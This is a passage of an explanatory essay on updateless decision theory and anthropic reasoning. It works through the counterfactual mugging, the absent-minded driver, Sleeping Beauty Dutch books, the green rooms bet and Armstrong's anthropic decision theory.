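Suppose the answer to X has no effect on what happens in the worlds where X never arrives, or on which worlds those are. Those worlds then contribute a constant to expected utility, so the best answer to X is the one that maximizes the contribution from the worlds where X does arrive. Someone who updated on X's arrival would give the same answer. For example, a blackjack player who follows UDT plays a pair of eights like anyone else, because her choice has no effect on the games in which she was dealt something different.

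The updating here concerns worlds, and a world keeps its prior weight even if X arrives in it twice. The second arrival matters only because the agent's answer has effects at that arrival too. This matches the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with the minimal reference class, one of the rules for counting observers.

The counterfactual mugging violates the condition because the agent's balance in the tails world depends on its answer to "heads", an input S never receives there. The condition can also fail because the answer affects whether the input arrives. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe such a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly. She sends it a message asking for $100 million in exactly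 two situations: if there is no scandal and it would pay, or if there is a scandal and it would refuse. The message explains all this.

An agent that updates on the message and then reasons evidentially will pay. Given the message, paying means that there is no scandal and a loss of $100 million, whereas refusing means a scandal and a loss of $150 million. But paying is a much worse policy when judged from the prior. An agent that would pay receives the message 99.6% of the time, so it loses 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million, or $100.2 million on average. An agent that would refuse loses an average of only 0.004 × $150 million, or $0.6 million, which is what it would have lost without the researcher. UDT therefore refuses. Causal decision theory also refuses, because paying can't undo a scandal.

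### What the agent must already have

The formula assumes that the agent already has a list of possible worlds and a prior over them. Dai suggested that a general theory should by default cover every mathematical structure, since one can't rule out that all of them exist. A puzzle's author supplies the list, but in real life it would have to cover everything the agent might ever encounter and how each thing would respond to each policy. *Embedded Agency* concludes that UDT only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee all possible situations.

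Even a small problem can have far too many policies to search. Suppose an agent acts ten times, choosing between two acts each time, and makes one of two possible observations between each act and the next. It could face 1,023 different situations, so it has 2^1023 policies to compare, or about 10^308. *UDT1.01* argues that no shortcut will work in general, because for any policy one can invent a world that rewards that policy and punishes every other. Its more damaging complaint is that a prior detailed enough to rank all those policies contains an enormous amount of information about the world, which an ordinary agent would have had to learn. UDT builds that information in from the start without explaining where it came from. This seems right to me as a criticism of UDT as a design, though it leaves open whether UDT correctly identifies the best policy.

 

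Second, the agent needs a utility function over execution histories. People care about friends, music and not being in pain, but the record of a program's run doesn't explicitly contain any of these. Dai called translating ordinary preferences faithfully into preferences about programs a major open problem. The function must also specify whose welfare counts, which is especially important when there are copies.

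Third, the agent needs a description of itself as a program, so that it can find the places where the world depends on its output. These places are labeled in the puzzles but not in a physical universe. Soares and Fallenstein raise a similar difficulty for causal decision theory. An accurate description of the world contains transistors or neurons but no single item called "the agent's action", and it is hard to draw a line around an agent spread over several machines.

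Finally, the agent needs M to handle logical uncertainty, which may be the hardest requirement. What S returns on input X is a mathematical fact, like the sum of two numbers. If S returns A, asking what would happen if it returned B means asking about something impossible. Conditional probability doesn't obviously help, because it is undefined when the condition has probability zero. Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do isn't enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that almost always takes the worse of two acts, and takes the better one only if cosmic rays have scrambled its circuits. Conditional on taking the better act, the agent is probably broken, so the better act looks bad.

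Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that nobody had fully formalized UDT. McAllister's formula is precise, but it takes M as given without specifying it, so her remark still holds. Kosoy's own proposal for the same puzzles, infra-Bayesianism, replaces the single prior with sets of probability distributions and evaluates a policy by how it does in the worst case.

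### Two close relatives

Benja Fallenstein's Simple Updateless Decision Theory (SUDT) avoids the problem of M by assuming it is already solved. You list the possible worlds with their prior probabilities, the situations the agent may face, and the acts available in each. You also specify an outcome for every combination of a world and a policy. SUDT then selects the policy with the highest expected utility. This is enough for most puzzles about copies and makes them easy to calculate. It also makes clear what the theory requires of an agent. In Fallenstein's version of the counterfactual mugging, a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads has landed heads. If the agent says "H", the world will flourish, and if it says "T", the predictor will destroy the world. Had the coin landed tails, the world would have flourished only if the predictor expected the agent to say "T". The world has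 a 1/1,000 prior chance of flourishing under a policy of saying "H" and a 999/1,000 chance under a policy of saying "T", so an agent following SUDT says "T" and the predictor destroys the world.

Functional decision theory (FDT) addresses the problem that SUDT assumes away. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) credit Dai, among others, with similar ideas. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision function would have the best results. The paper compares an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator influences the other, but if both work properly, they give the same answer. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the systems' behavior "subjunctively depends" on it. When an FDT agent chooses, it considers everything that subjunctively depends on its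 decision function.

An FDT agent ignores mere correlations between her choice and other facts. Suppose a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who reasons evidentially may refuse to smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't compute any part of her decision.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* describes FDT, as first defined, as a combination of updatelessness and a different notion of causality. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, neither player observes anything before choosing, so updatelessness makes no difference, and the players cooperate only because of the different notion of causality. Dai accepts updatelessness but has reservations about this notion of causality. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a causal diagram with the function's output as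 a node, and ask what would follow from setting that node to a different value. Dai would rather condition on the statement that S returns Y, using probabilities that allow for uncertainty about mathematics.

Neither approach yet fully explains how to get the probabilities. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post by a philosopher who refereed the FDT paper for a journal, objects that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a false assumption. If the function returns A, then supposing that it returns B implies that the predictor's box is both full and empty. The referee also asks whether the function's answers to other problems would stay the same if its answer to one problem were different. The 2009 version of UDT faced this question in the numbered rooms, where the agent had to guess what S would return on the other input. Choosing a whole policy answers this question, because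 a policy specifies every output, but the first objection remains because the policies that the agent doesn't choose are still impossible.

The referee wonders why anyone would suppose something impossible when an agent could suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses B, which is false but possible. This would bring back a thought about "me", but the thought would be about what kind of agent I am, and all my copies could share it.

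## Can an agent that does locate itself reach the same choices?

An agent that assigns probabilities to where it might be can often follow the policy an updateless agent would choose, provided its rule for forming those probabilities suits its way of evaluating acts. Economists and philosophers worked out which probability rules suit which ways of evaluating acts by studying the absent-minded driver problem and bets offered to Sleeping Beauty.

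### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Economists call this imperfect recall, though it needn't involve a bad memory. An organization has the same problem if it gives one set of instructions to agents who can't talk to each other.

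The driver gets 0 if he plans to exit and 1 if he plans to drive on. He can do better by leaving it to chance. Let p be his probability of driving on at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1−p) and ends up at the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth 4p(1−p) + p², or 4p − 3p². This reaches its maximum of 4/3 when p is 2/3. An updateless agent would adopt this plan in the bar and keep to it.

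Suppose the driver adopts it too, but thinks again when he reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second on 2/3 of his trips, so over many trips 3/5 of his arrivals would be at the first. He therefore gives credence 3/5 to being there. This is how a thirder reasons about Sleeping Beauty. Now he picks a new p for this exit and any later one. The new p is worth 4p − 3p² if he is at the first exit, and 4(1−p) + p, or 4 − 3p, if he is at the second. His expected payoff is

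3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p),

which is highest when p is 1/3. By his own lights, switching from 2/3 to 1/3 raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. Judged from the bar, it lowers the value of his plan from 4/3 to 1. Yet he knew all along that he would reach an exit, and his preferences haven't changed.

One error in this calculation is that he keeps his credence fixed at 3/5 while changing the p it depends on. If he drove on only 1/3 of the time, 3/4 of his arrivals would be at the first exit, and with that credence he would want to change p again, to 1/2. These revisions settle at a p of 4/9. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein's (1997) reply to critics, describes this plan, which exits with probability 5/9, as the only one that a driver who thinks this way won't want to revise. Judged from the bar, it is worth about 1.19, so making his credence match his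 plan doesn't get him back to 4/3.

### Choosing for one exit at a time

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) deny that there is a paradox. On their account, a driver at an exit can decide only what to do there. He must take his behavior at the other exit as given, though he knows he reasons the same way at both.

Suppose he expects to drive on with probability 2/3 at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, exiting gets him 0, and driving on gets him 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2 on average. If he is at the second, exiting gets him 4 and driving on gets him 1. His credences are 3/5 for the first exit and 2/5 for the second, so exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6, and driving on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. Since these are equal, he has no reason to depart from his plan.

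This is a causal decision theorist's reasoning. It makes the best plan acceptable at the exit, but it has trouble if the driver can't randomize. If he expects to drive on at the other exit, he thinks he is equally likely to be at either one, so he wants to exit, which is worth 2, rather than drive on, which is worth 1. But if he expects to exit at the other one, he must be at the first, so he wants to drive on. He therefore rejects whichever plan he expects to follow, although driving on is clearly the better plan when he is planning at the bar.

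In *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), a LessWrong post, Dai asks why the driver doesn't simply remember or recalculate the best plan and carry it out, which is what UDT recommends. Dai writes the trip as a program that calls the agent once at each exit it reaches, with a separate random string as input each time. The agent finds that its average payoff is highest if it exits on a third of the possible strings. In the comments, Dai concedes that a procedure with no "probability of being at X" in it doesn't seem very satisfying as an account of what to believe.

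Piccione and Rubinstein weren't persuaded by the causal account either. Aumann and his colleagues had called control over the other exit a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what mysterious process would convince a driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

A driver who takes that evidence seriously treats his choice as a choice for both exits. He then needs a different rule for his beliefs. Schwarz (2008) argues in *The Absentminded Driver* that the paradox arises only for thirders. A halfer was already certain that he would reach an exit, so reaching one doesn't change his probabilities for how the trip will end. Under the best plan, those probabilities are 1/3 for the disastrous area, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel, so the plan is still worth 4/3. If he reconsiders p for both exits, he again maximizes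 4p − 3p² and gets 2/3.

The thirder gives double weight to trips that pass through two exits. His probabilities become 1/5, 4/15 and 8/15, so he values the same plan at 1.6. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, who took part in the 1997 debate, pointed out that, oddly, this driver would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip while in the bar, but would refuse it at the first exit he came to. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry accept that absent-mindedness can change probabilities without new information. This doesn't make the causal driver's decision worse, because he counts only one exit when he evaluates his act.

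### Bets that lose whichever way the coin lands

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have used Dutch books to test beliefs, since being open to one looks like a sign of irrationality. Christopher Hitchcock published one against halfers in 2004. Briggs published one in 2010 that depends on how Beauty makes decisions as well as on what she believes.

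*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* gives the stakes of Briggs's bets, including a small sweetener, set here at 10 cents, that makes Beauty strictly prefer to accept. On Sunday, she can take a bet that wins her $15.20 on heads and loses her $14.90 on tails, which is favorable whatever she thinks about waking. Each time she wakes, she can take another bet that loses her $19.90 on heads and wins her $5.10 on tails.

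A thirder who uses EDT reasons that if the coin landed tails, she makes the same choice on both days, so accepting wins her $10.20 in total. She values the bet at 1/3 × (−$19.90) + 2/3 × $10.20, or about 17 cents, and accepts. She ends up losing $4.70 whether the coin landed heads, in which case she has won $15.20 and lost $19.90, or tails, in which case she has lost $14.90 and won $10.20.

A thirder who uses CDT counts only today's $5.10 and refuses. A halfer who uses EDT also refuses, because she counts both days' winnings but gives tails a probability of only 1/2. A halfer who uses CDT refuses too, but she accepts the bets in Hitchcock's Dutch book, which lose her $5 however the coin lands. On Sunday she bets $15 on tails at even odds, and at each waking she bets $10 on heads at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 and loses $10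 twice. The table shows how each Beauty values the waking bets, with 10 cents added to each outcome of Hitchcock's waking bet.

| Beauty | Briggs's waking bet | Hitchcock's waking bet |
|---|---|---|
| Thirder using CDT | −$3.23 | −$3.23 |
| Halfer using EDT | −$4.85 | −$4.85 |
| Thirder using EDT | +$0.17 | −$9.83 |
| Halfer using CDT | −$7.40 | +$0.10 |

A policy of accepting either waking bet is worth −$4.85 by the prior. A halfer who uses EDT calculates the same value. A thirder who uses CDT calculates that value divided by 1.5, the average number of wakings, so she makes the same choice. The other two combinations give values with no such relation to the prior value, because one counts the second waking twice and the other omits it. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* accordingly defends halfers against Hitchcock's Dutch book by arguing that CDT is the wrong decision theory for Beauty.

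Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes the same complaint about double counting without using a Dutch book argument. In his example, you think a mathematical statement is as likely to be true as false, and a calculator that is 99% reliable reports that it is true. He thinks you should clearly bet as if you were 99% confident, and that betting at 99.9% odds would be very bad.

An agent that locates itself can go wrong by counting the same factor twice. This is easiest to see when the agent has many copies, each with a separate calculator. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true", and if it is false, 1% do. A copy that sees "true" and updates in the thirder's way moves from even odds to odds of 99 to 1. If it also reasons evidentially and cares about all the copies' winnings, it multiplies by 99 again, because 99 times as many copies share its decision if the statement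 is true. It then bets as if the odds were 9,801 to 1, whereas a policy chosen from the prior uses the factor of 99 only once.

A Dutch book counts against someone only if the bookmaker has no unfair advantage. Hitchcock showed this with an example of a flawed Dutch book against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays 15 for a ticket worth 30 on heads, and on Monday she pays 20 for a ticket worth 30 on tails. She loses 5 either way, but only because the bookmaker knows to stay away on Tuesday. If she knew the bookmaker's plan, she would infer from the offer that it was Monday and refuse. In the two books in the table, she would still lose even if the bookmaker slept and forgot along with her and she knew the whole scheme in advance.

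### Which pairings fit the best policy

Building on work by Briggs and by Piccione and Rubinstein, the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed how far these matches extend. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* restates and proves their results for any finite decision problem with one agent. The agent's decision points are grouped so that she can't tell apart the points within a group. A policy gives the probability of each act for each group, and she randomizes afresh at every decision point. She knows the structure of the problem and her own policy, and her utility depends only on the whole course of events.

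The results use general versions of the two belief rules:

- Under generalized thirding, her credence in being at a certain point is the probability of reaching that point, divided by the expected number of visits to its group. For the driver at the first exit, this is 1 divided by 5/3, or 3/5.
- Under generalized double halving, her credence in a complete course of events that visits the group is its prior probability, divided by the probability of visiting the group at all. How many times it does so makes no difference.

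The causal reasoner again considers changing her act at this point only, while the evidential reasoner considers changing hers at every point in the group. Both treat what they do in other groups as fixed. A policy is stable for an agent if she does not prefer to depart from it in any group she might actually reach. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every policy that is best by the prior is stable for a double halfer who uses EDT, and that every policy stable for her is also stable for a thirder who uses CDT.

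The first part holds because the evidential double halfer in effect calculates the prior value of a changed policy. Her updating is as harmless as the blackjack player's, because her acts in the group can't affect whether she visits it or what happens if she doesn't.

The causal thirder can work out only how small changes to her policy would affect its prior value. Suppose she made an act slightly more likely at every point in the group. The effect on the prior value is the sum of the effects at each point, weighted by the chance of reaching it. Her credences contain these same weights, so she can calculate whether the prior value would rise or fall. If her policy is already the best one, no small change can improve it, so she sees no reason to change it.

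It matters that the halfer is a double halfer. Kai Draper and Joel Pust showed that one can exploit a Lewisian halfer by telling her that it is Monday before offering a bet, because her credence in heads then rises to 2/3. For example, she might bet $15 on tails at even odds on Sunday, then risk $20 to win $10 on heads on Monday. She loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and whether she uses CDT or EDT.

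The groups also have to be separate, so that if the agent at one point thinks it might be at another, then at that other point it also thinks it might be at the first. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board drops this assumption and constructs a case where the best plan is no longer acceptable to a driver who decides one exit at a time.

### Stable but worse policies

The theorem guarantees only that an agent with the right pairing can follow the best policy without wanting to change. She may be just as content with a worse policy, so she won't necessarily find the best one.

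In an example from the paper on computational complexity, an agent can go left, go right or stop. If she goes right straight away, she can then earn 1 by pressing Y. If she goes left, she faces the same choice again without knowing that it is the second time, and if she then goes right, she can earn 5 by pressing X. If her policy is to stop, and to press X if she gets the chance, she earns nothing. A causal thirder won't change this policy, because changing her action at only one moment can't take her left and then right. An evidential double halfer considers tossing a coin between left and right at both moments. This gives her a 1/4 chance of earning 5, which is worth 1.25, so she switches.

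But she can get stuck too. If her policy is to go right and press Y, she earns 1. Going left more often doesn't help while she plans to press Y, and pressing X doesn't help while she plans to go right immediately. To do better, she would have to change both parts of her policy at once, but she considers only one group at a time. The 2009 version of UDT failed in the numbered rooms for the same reason, and choosing a whole policy solves both problems.

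### When the match breaks down

The evidential double halfer assumes that her choice in one group is no evidence about her choices in others. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a case where this assumption fails and an evidential decision theorist accepts bets that together guarantee a loss.

Beauty now wakes on both Monday and Tuesday, and on Tuesday she has no memory of Monday. One coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. A second determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite color to Monday's. Before the experiment, she can pay 20 for a bet that pays 42 if the second coin lands "grey". Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, she can pay 24 for a bet that pays 33 if the second coin landed "opposite".

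If she wakes in a white room, three equally likely possibilities remain: it is Monday and the room on Tuesday will be grey, it is Monday and the room on Tuesday will be black, or it is Tuesday and the room on Monday was black. Halfers and thirders agree on this, because no possible world contains two white rooms. The second coin therefore landed "opposite" with probability 2/3. A causal reasoner expects the bet to pay 2/3 × 33 = 22, which is less than it costs, so she refuses it.

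An evidential reasoner sees that she would face the same decision in the black room, only with a different color. If she accepts here, she presumably accepts there too, and gains 9 each time if the coin landed "opposite". She values accepting at 2/3 × 18 − 1/3 × 24 = 4, so she takes the bet. If the coin landed "grey", she has won 22 on the first bet and lost 24 on the second, and if it landed "opposite", she has lost 20 and won 18, so she is down 2 either way.

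Conitzer traces the error to a possible world that the agent has ruled out. If Monday's room is black and Tuesday's is grey, she loses 24 by accepting in black rooms, but when she is in a white room, she knows that this isn't the actual world. She therefore counts the black rooms where accepting is profitable and omits the one where it loses money. Under her prior, the policy of accepting in both white and black rooms has an expected value of −3.

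She could avoid the loss by denying that her choice in a white room is evidence about her choice in a black one. Conitzer finds this unreasonable, and it does seem arbitrary. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we expect her to be kind to people on her right too. Two psychological twins with a joint bank account would accept the same losing bets without any amnesia, if one woke in white rooms and the other in black ones.

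Conitzer blames evidential decision theory. He argues that the evidential reasoner wrongly counts the effects of her act at several places, and that the halfer wrongly ignores how many places share her evidence. These two mistakes cancel out in ordinary Sleeping Beauty cases, but not when places are alike yet distinguishable. However, the fault could equally lie in updating on the color of the room, since an evidential reasoner who kept all the worlds in the calculation would get −3 and refuse.

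*Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) shows that a thirder who uses CDT makes the choices with the highest expected payoff, calculated from the prior, in what it calls "additive games", where, roughly, the total payoff is the sum of the payoffs from each waking. This result doesn't cover the driver, because what he gains by driving on at the first exit depends on what he does at the second.

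### Ten people and a red jacket

*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a case with the opposite structure, in which people have the same evidence but may not act alike. You and nine other people close your eyes. God picks one of the ten at random and tosses a fair coin. God puts a red jacket on only the chosen person if the coin lands heads, and on all ten people if it lands tails. Everyone in a red jacket can then accept a deal that pays them $(1 + C) if the coin landed heads and costs them $1 if it landed tails. You see that you have a red jacket, but you can't see the other people.

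Before the toss, you have a 1/20 chance of being in a position to collect and a 1/2 chance of being in a position to pay. Accepting is therefore worth (1 + C)/20 − 1/2, which is negative whenever C is below 9.

A halfer may reason that someone was going to get a jacket either way, and keep her credence in heads at 1/2. If she uses EDT, is certain that all ten people would choose alike and cares equally about everyone's money, she weighs a gain of 1 + C against a loss of 10. She accepts only if C is above 9, as she should. But the others might differ from her in ways she isn't aware of. Suppose she takes her choice to settle what four of them do but to be no evidence about the other five. Then she weighs 1 + C against 5 and accepts if C is above 4. If she cares only about her own money, she accepts whenever C is above zero.

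Becoming a thirder doesn't reliably help. Her credence in tails is then 10/11, so if she cares only about her own money, she gets the right threshold of 9. But if she cares about everyone's money and assumes her choice determines what four others do, she compares 1 + C with 50 and turns down good deals unless C is above 49.

An agent choosing a policy from the prior gets 9 in all of these cases. Suppose her policy settles what k people do, including herself, and she cares about all of them. If the coin lands heads, the chance that one of the k gets the jacket is k/10. If it lands tails, they lose k dollars in total. The expected gain and loss are both proportional to k, so k doesn't affect which policy is better. To make the same choices, a self-locating agent needs to know how closely the others' choices follow hers and pick a belief rule that compensates for exactly that.

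### What each method costs

An agent that is uncertain where it is can sometimes make the same choice as one that follows the best policy, even when a predictor is involved. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Under causal decision theory, you would normally take both. But the predictor may make its forecast by simulating you, and you may be unable to tell whether you are the simulation. If you think there is a 50% chance that you are, taking one box has a 50% chance of losing you $1,000 and a 50% chance of causing the predictor to fill the box. A causal reasoner who cares about the real person's money will therefore take one box. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies general versions of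 this approach. The agent must have quite specific beliefs about where it might be, whereas an updateless agent doesn't need these beliefs on top of its account of how the predictor works.

A self-locating agent also needs a policy before it can have these credences. The driver's credence of 3/5 comes from his plan to drive on 2/3 of the time, and it changes if the plan does. If the plan never leads to a situation, both rules divide zero by zero there and give no credence. *Imperfect-Recall Games* mentions this as a technical reason to judge acts by their effect on prior expected utility, since acts in a situation that never arises have no effect on it. The paper also argues that judging acts this way suits AI systems and teams better.

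The updateless agent needs no beliefs about which decision point it is at, but it may need more computation. Finding the best policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P equals NP, even when there is only one group of decision points and no course of events has more than three steps. A policy that is stable for a causal thirder is probably easier to find. Her calculations give the slope of the policy's prior value, so she can start from any policy and make small improvements until none are left. This leads to the best plan in the driver's case, because 4p − 3p² has a single peak, but in a problem with several peaks it may lead to a lower one.

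## What does choosing a policy say about the classic puzzles?

An agent that picks its policy from the prior can answer the best-known puzzles about observers with a few lines of arithmetic. Some of the answers depend on whether the agent adds up or averages its copies' outcomes, which is rarely specified in the puzzles.

### The green rooms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of the paper on functional decision theory, devised a bet that an agent with copies wants to refuse beforehand and accept afterwards. An experimenter's coin is a binary digit of pi that you don't know. While you sleep, he turns you into twenty people. On heads, 18 wake up in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. He then asks everyone in a green room whether he should give $1 to each person in a green room and take $3 from each person in a red one. He does it only if they all say yes. You care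 equally about all twenty people.

If everyone says yes, the group gains 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 on heads and loses 18 × $3 − 2 × $1 = $52 on tails. Judged from the prior, a policy of saying yes in green rooms is therefore worth

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20.

Now you wake up in a green room. Nine times as many people wake up in green rooms on heads as on tails, so you become 90% confident of heads. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) gives this answer, and so does the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) if the reference class is all twenty people. You assume that the others in green rooms will answer as you do, and calculate that saying yes is worth

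0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = $5.60.

An updateless agent follows the first calculation and says no. The second calculation is wrong because it counts the $12 gain 18 times, once for each person who might be making the calculation if the coin lands heads, and the $52 loss only twice. The sum (18 × $12 − 2 × $52)/20 also comes to $5.60. But the experimenter makes the payments only once, however many people agreed to them.

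The same problem arises even if the agent doesn't care about the copies. Yudkowsky also considered an agent that wants only paperclips and is offered a bet that creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. Under the prior probabilities, accepting loses one paperclip on average, but after waking in a green room the agent expects accepting to gain 0.6 of a paperclip.

An agent choosing a policy still takes the color of the room into account. If each yes set off a separate round of payments, there would be 18 rounds on heads and 2 on tails. Saying yes would then be worth 0.5 × 18 × $12 − 0.5 × 2 × $52 = $56 under the prior, so an updateless agent would accept.

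Nick Bostrom suggested to Yudkowsky that the original bet should be evaluated by dividing responsibility. On heads you are one of 18 people who bring about the gain, so you count an eighteenth of it, and on tails you count half of the loss. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = −$2, so you refuse. This works because dividing by 18 and by 2 cancels the factors that the update introduced. Yudkowsky's first reaction was distaste, and the principle seems ad hoc. Any one person in a green room can stop the payments by saying no, so it is hard to see how she is only an eighteenth responsible for them.

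### The same bet without copies

The LessWrong reader Psy-Kosh noticed that the puzzle needs no copying. In a version with the same numbers, twenty people agree on a strategy, and then each takes a marble from an urn without showing it to anyone. The urn holds either 18 green marbles and 2 red ones or the reverse, with equal probability. If everyone with a green marble says yes, the group wins $1 for each green marble and loses $3 for each red one.

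Alice draws a green marble. The chance of this was 18/20 if the urn is mostly green and 2/20 if it is mostly red, so by ordinary updating she should be 90% confident that it is mostly green. In the green rooms case, someone could resist the update by saying that there were going to be people in green rooms either way. That reply is much less plausible here, because Alice knows exactly who she is and could easily have drawn a red marble. So if the green rooms case is an argument against updating on one's own place in the world, the marble case is an equally good argument against updating on the color of a marble.

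Whether Alice's 90% is a good guide depends on who decides. Suppose only Alice can decide, and only if she draws green. By the prior, a policy of accepting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $12 − 0.5 × 0.1 × $52 = $2.80, so she should accept, and she reaches the same answer using her updated credence. If instead someone picks one holder of a green marble at random to decide for the group, Alice has a 1/20 chance of being picked whichever urn it is, so being picked brings her credence back to 1/2, and she refuses. In Psy-Kosh's bet, everyone with a green marble has to decide, and Alice makes a mistake if she updates like a lone decider while treating her answer as the whole group's.

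The statistician Radford Neal thinks she should keep the credence of 90% and drop the assumption about the group. In *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* (2023), he points out that Alice can stop the bet but can't make it happen. If each of the other holders says yes with probability p, her own yes is worth

0.9 × p¹⁷ × $12 − 0.1 × p × $52,

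because 17 others must agree if the urn is mostly green and one other if it isn't. This is negative unless p is zero or above about 0.955. If the group has agreed to refuse, she has no reason to break the agreement.

Neal's analysis removes the conflict between her belief and the best policy, but it doesn't single out that policy. If p is 1, saying yes is worth $5.60, so when everyone says yes, no one has a reason to change either. Neal accepts that she should take the bet if she has good reason to think the others will. Other causal reasoners who update like thirders have the same weakness.

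Neal also reverses the payments, so that the group wins $3 for each red marble and loses $1 for each green one. Always saying yes is now worth $20 on average. Saying yes with probability 0.955 is worth $21.09, because the group wants the bet to go ahead when two people are asked rather than eighteen, and two people are more likely to all say yes. He takes this as a reason not to treat people as copies who must act alike. The result doesn't count against choosing a policy, because a policy can include randomizing, as it did for the absent-minded driver, provided each person gets a separate random input.

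Readers objected that Neal had made the problem easier, because disagreement costs the group nothing under his rules. One proposed that the bet go ahead if anyone says yes. With the original payments, each person should then say yes about 4.5% of the time. The bet would go ahead about 56% of the time if the urn is mostly green and 9% of the time if it isn't, for an expected gain of about $1.09 under the prior. Yudkowsky had suggested a $50 penalty for conflicting answers. Neal replied that a penalty gives people even less reason to break an agreement to refuse.

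*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* makes a related point in favor of updating. The clash with the prior arises only for someone who treats other people's choices as correlated with her own and also cares what happens to those people. According to the post, there is no apparent reason for the right credence to depend on either.

### What to pay for a ticket on tails

The green-room bet involves twenty people however the coin lands, so it makes no difference whether the agent cares about their total or average winnings. The distinction matters when the coin determines how many people there are, as in the version of Sleeping Beauty with created copies, where heads leads to one person and tails to two. Armstrong offers each person a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and asks how much she should pay for it.

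His answer, which he calls anthropic decision theory, uses only what halfers and thirders agree on: the coin is fair, the copies are identical and so act alike, and each has a certain utility function. Let x be the price in pounds, and suppose that a pound is always worth the same.

An agent who cares about the total counts a loss of x on heads and two gains of 1 − x on tails. Buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

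so she pays up to 2/3. An agent who cares about the average counts the tails gain once. For her, buying is worth

½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

and she pays up to 1/2. The first agent bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, though both give tails a probability of 1/2 throughout. An agent devoted to a single cause, such as making paperclips, also pays up to 2/3 if the copies put all their winnings towards it.

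The limit of 2/3 also applies to a Beauty with amnesia who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible. *Sleeping Kelly* finds that the betting plan she makes with this aim before going to sleep still looks best to her when she wakes. A small stake changes her wealth once on heads and twice on tails, so she gives tails double weight.

An outsider doesn't have to choose between totals and averages, because there is only one of him and he makes at most one bet. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* describes a Prince Probability who meets Beauty awake and lowers his credence in heads to 1/3. Suppose he is equally likely to visit on Monday or Tuesday, and buys himself one ticket if he finds her awake. The coin lands heads and he buys a ticket with probability 1/4, and it lands tails and he buys one with probability 1/2, so he breaks even at a price of 2/3.

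### Armstrong's principles

The calculations for total and average value are made from outside the experiment, so Armstrong needs a reason why someone inside it should follow them. He starts with a principle of consistency over time, under which an agent can commit herself to a future decision unless her future self will have forgotten the commitment or will want different things. In the original story, Beauty can do the calculation on Sunday and commit herself to the resulting price.

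Created copies did not exist on Sunday, so for them Armstrong adds the principle of irrelevant outside details. Under this principle, identical agents who face the same choices, consequences and probabilities should decide alike, however their situations came about. To support this, he imagines that Beauty also forgets everything before Monday, and that someone offers to restore those memories for a price while she decides about the ticket. She shouldn't pay, because the memories are irrelevant to the bet.

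Armstrong's third principle, "irrelevant inside details", applies to copies who are selfish towards each other. Under this principle, two situations call for the same decision if they allow the same combinations of choices and give each agent the same utilities. A causal decision theorist may object that this treats the copies' choices as linked. Armstrong replies that even she would want other people, including her own future copies, to follow the principle.

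The argument depends mostly on the principle of consistency. Someone who thinks there is no reason to follow a plan once it stops looking best will not accept that principle, and the calculations will not persuade them either.

Armstrong uses what he calls self-confirming linkings to extend the theory to people who aren't identical. A linking is a restriction on what two agents can jointly decide, such as "we will both do the same". It is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents who believe they will act alike both cooperate, so they do act alike. If they believe they will act differently, each expects to do better by defecting, so both defect and the belief is false. An agent following Armstrong's theory adopts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same, and then maximizes expected utility using the ordinary probabilities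 of the worlds.

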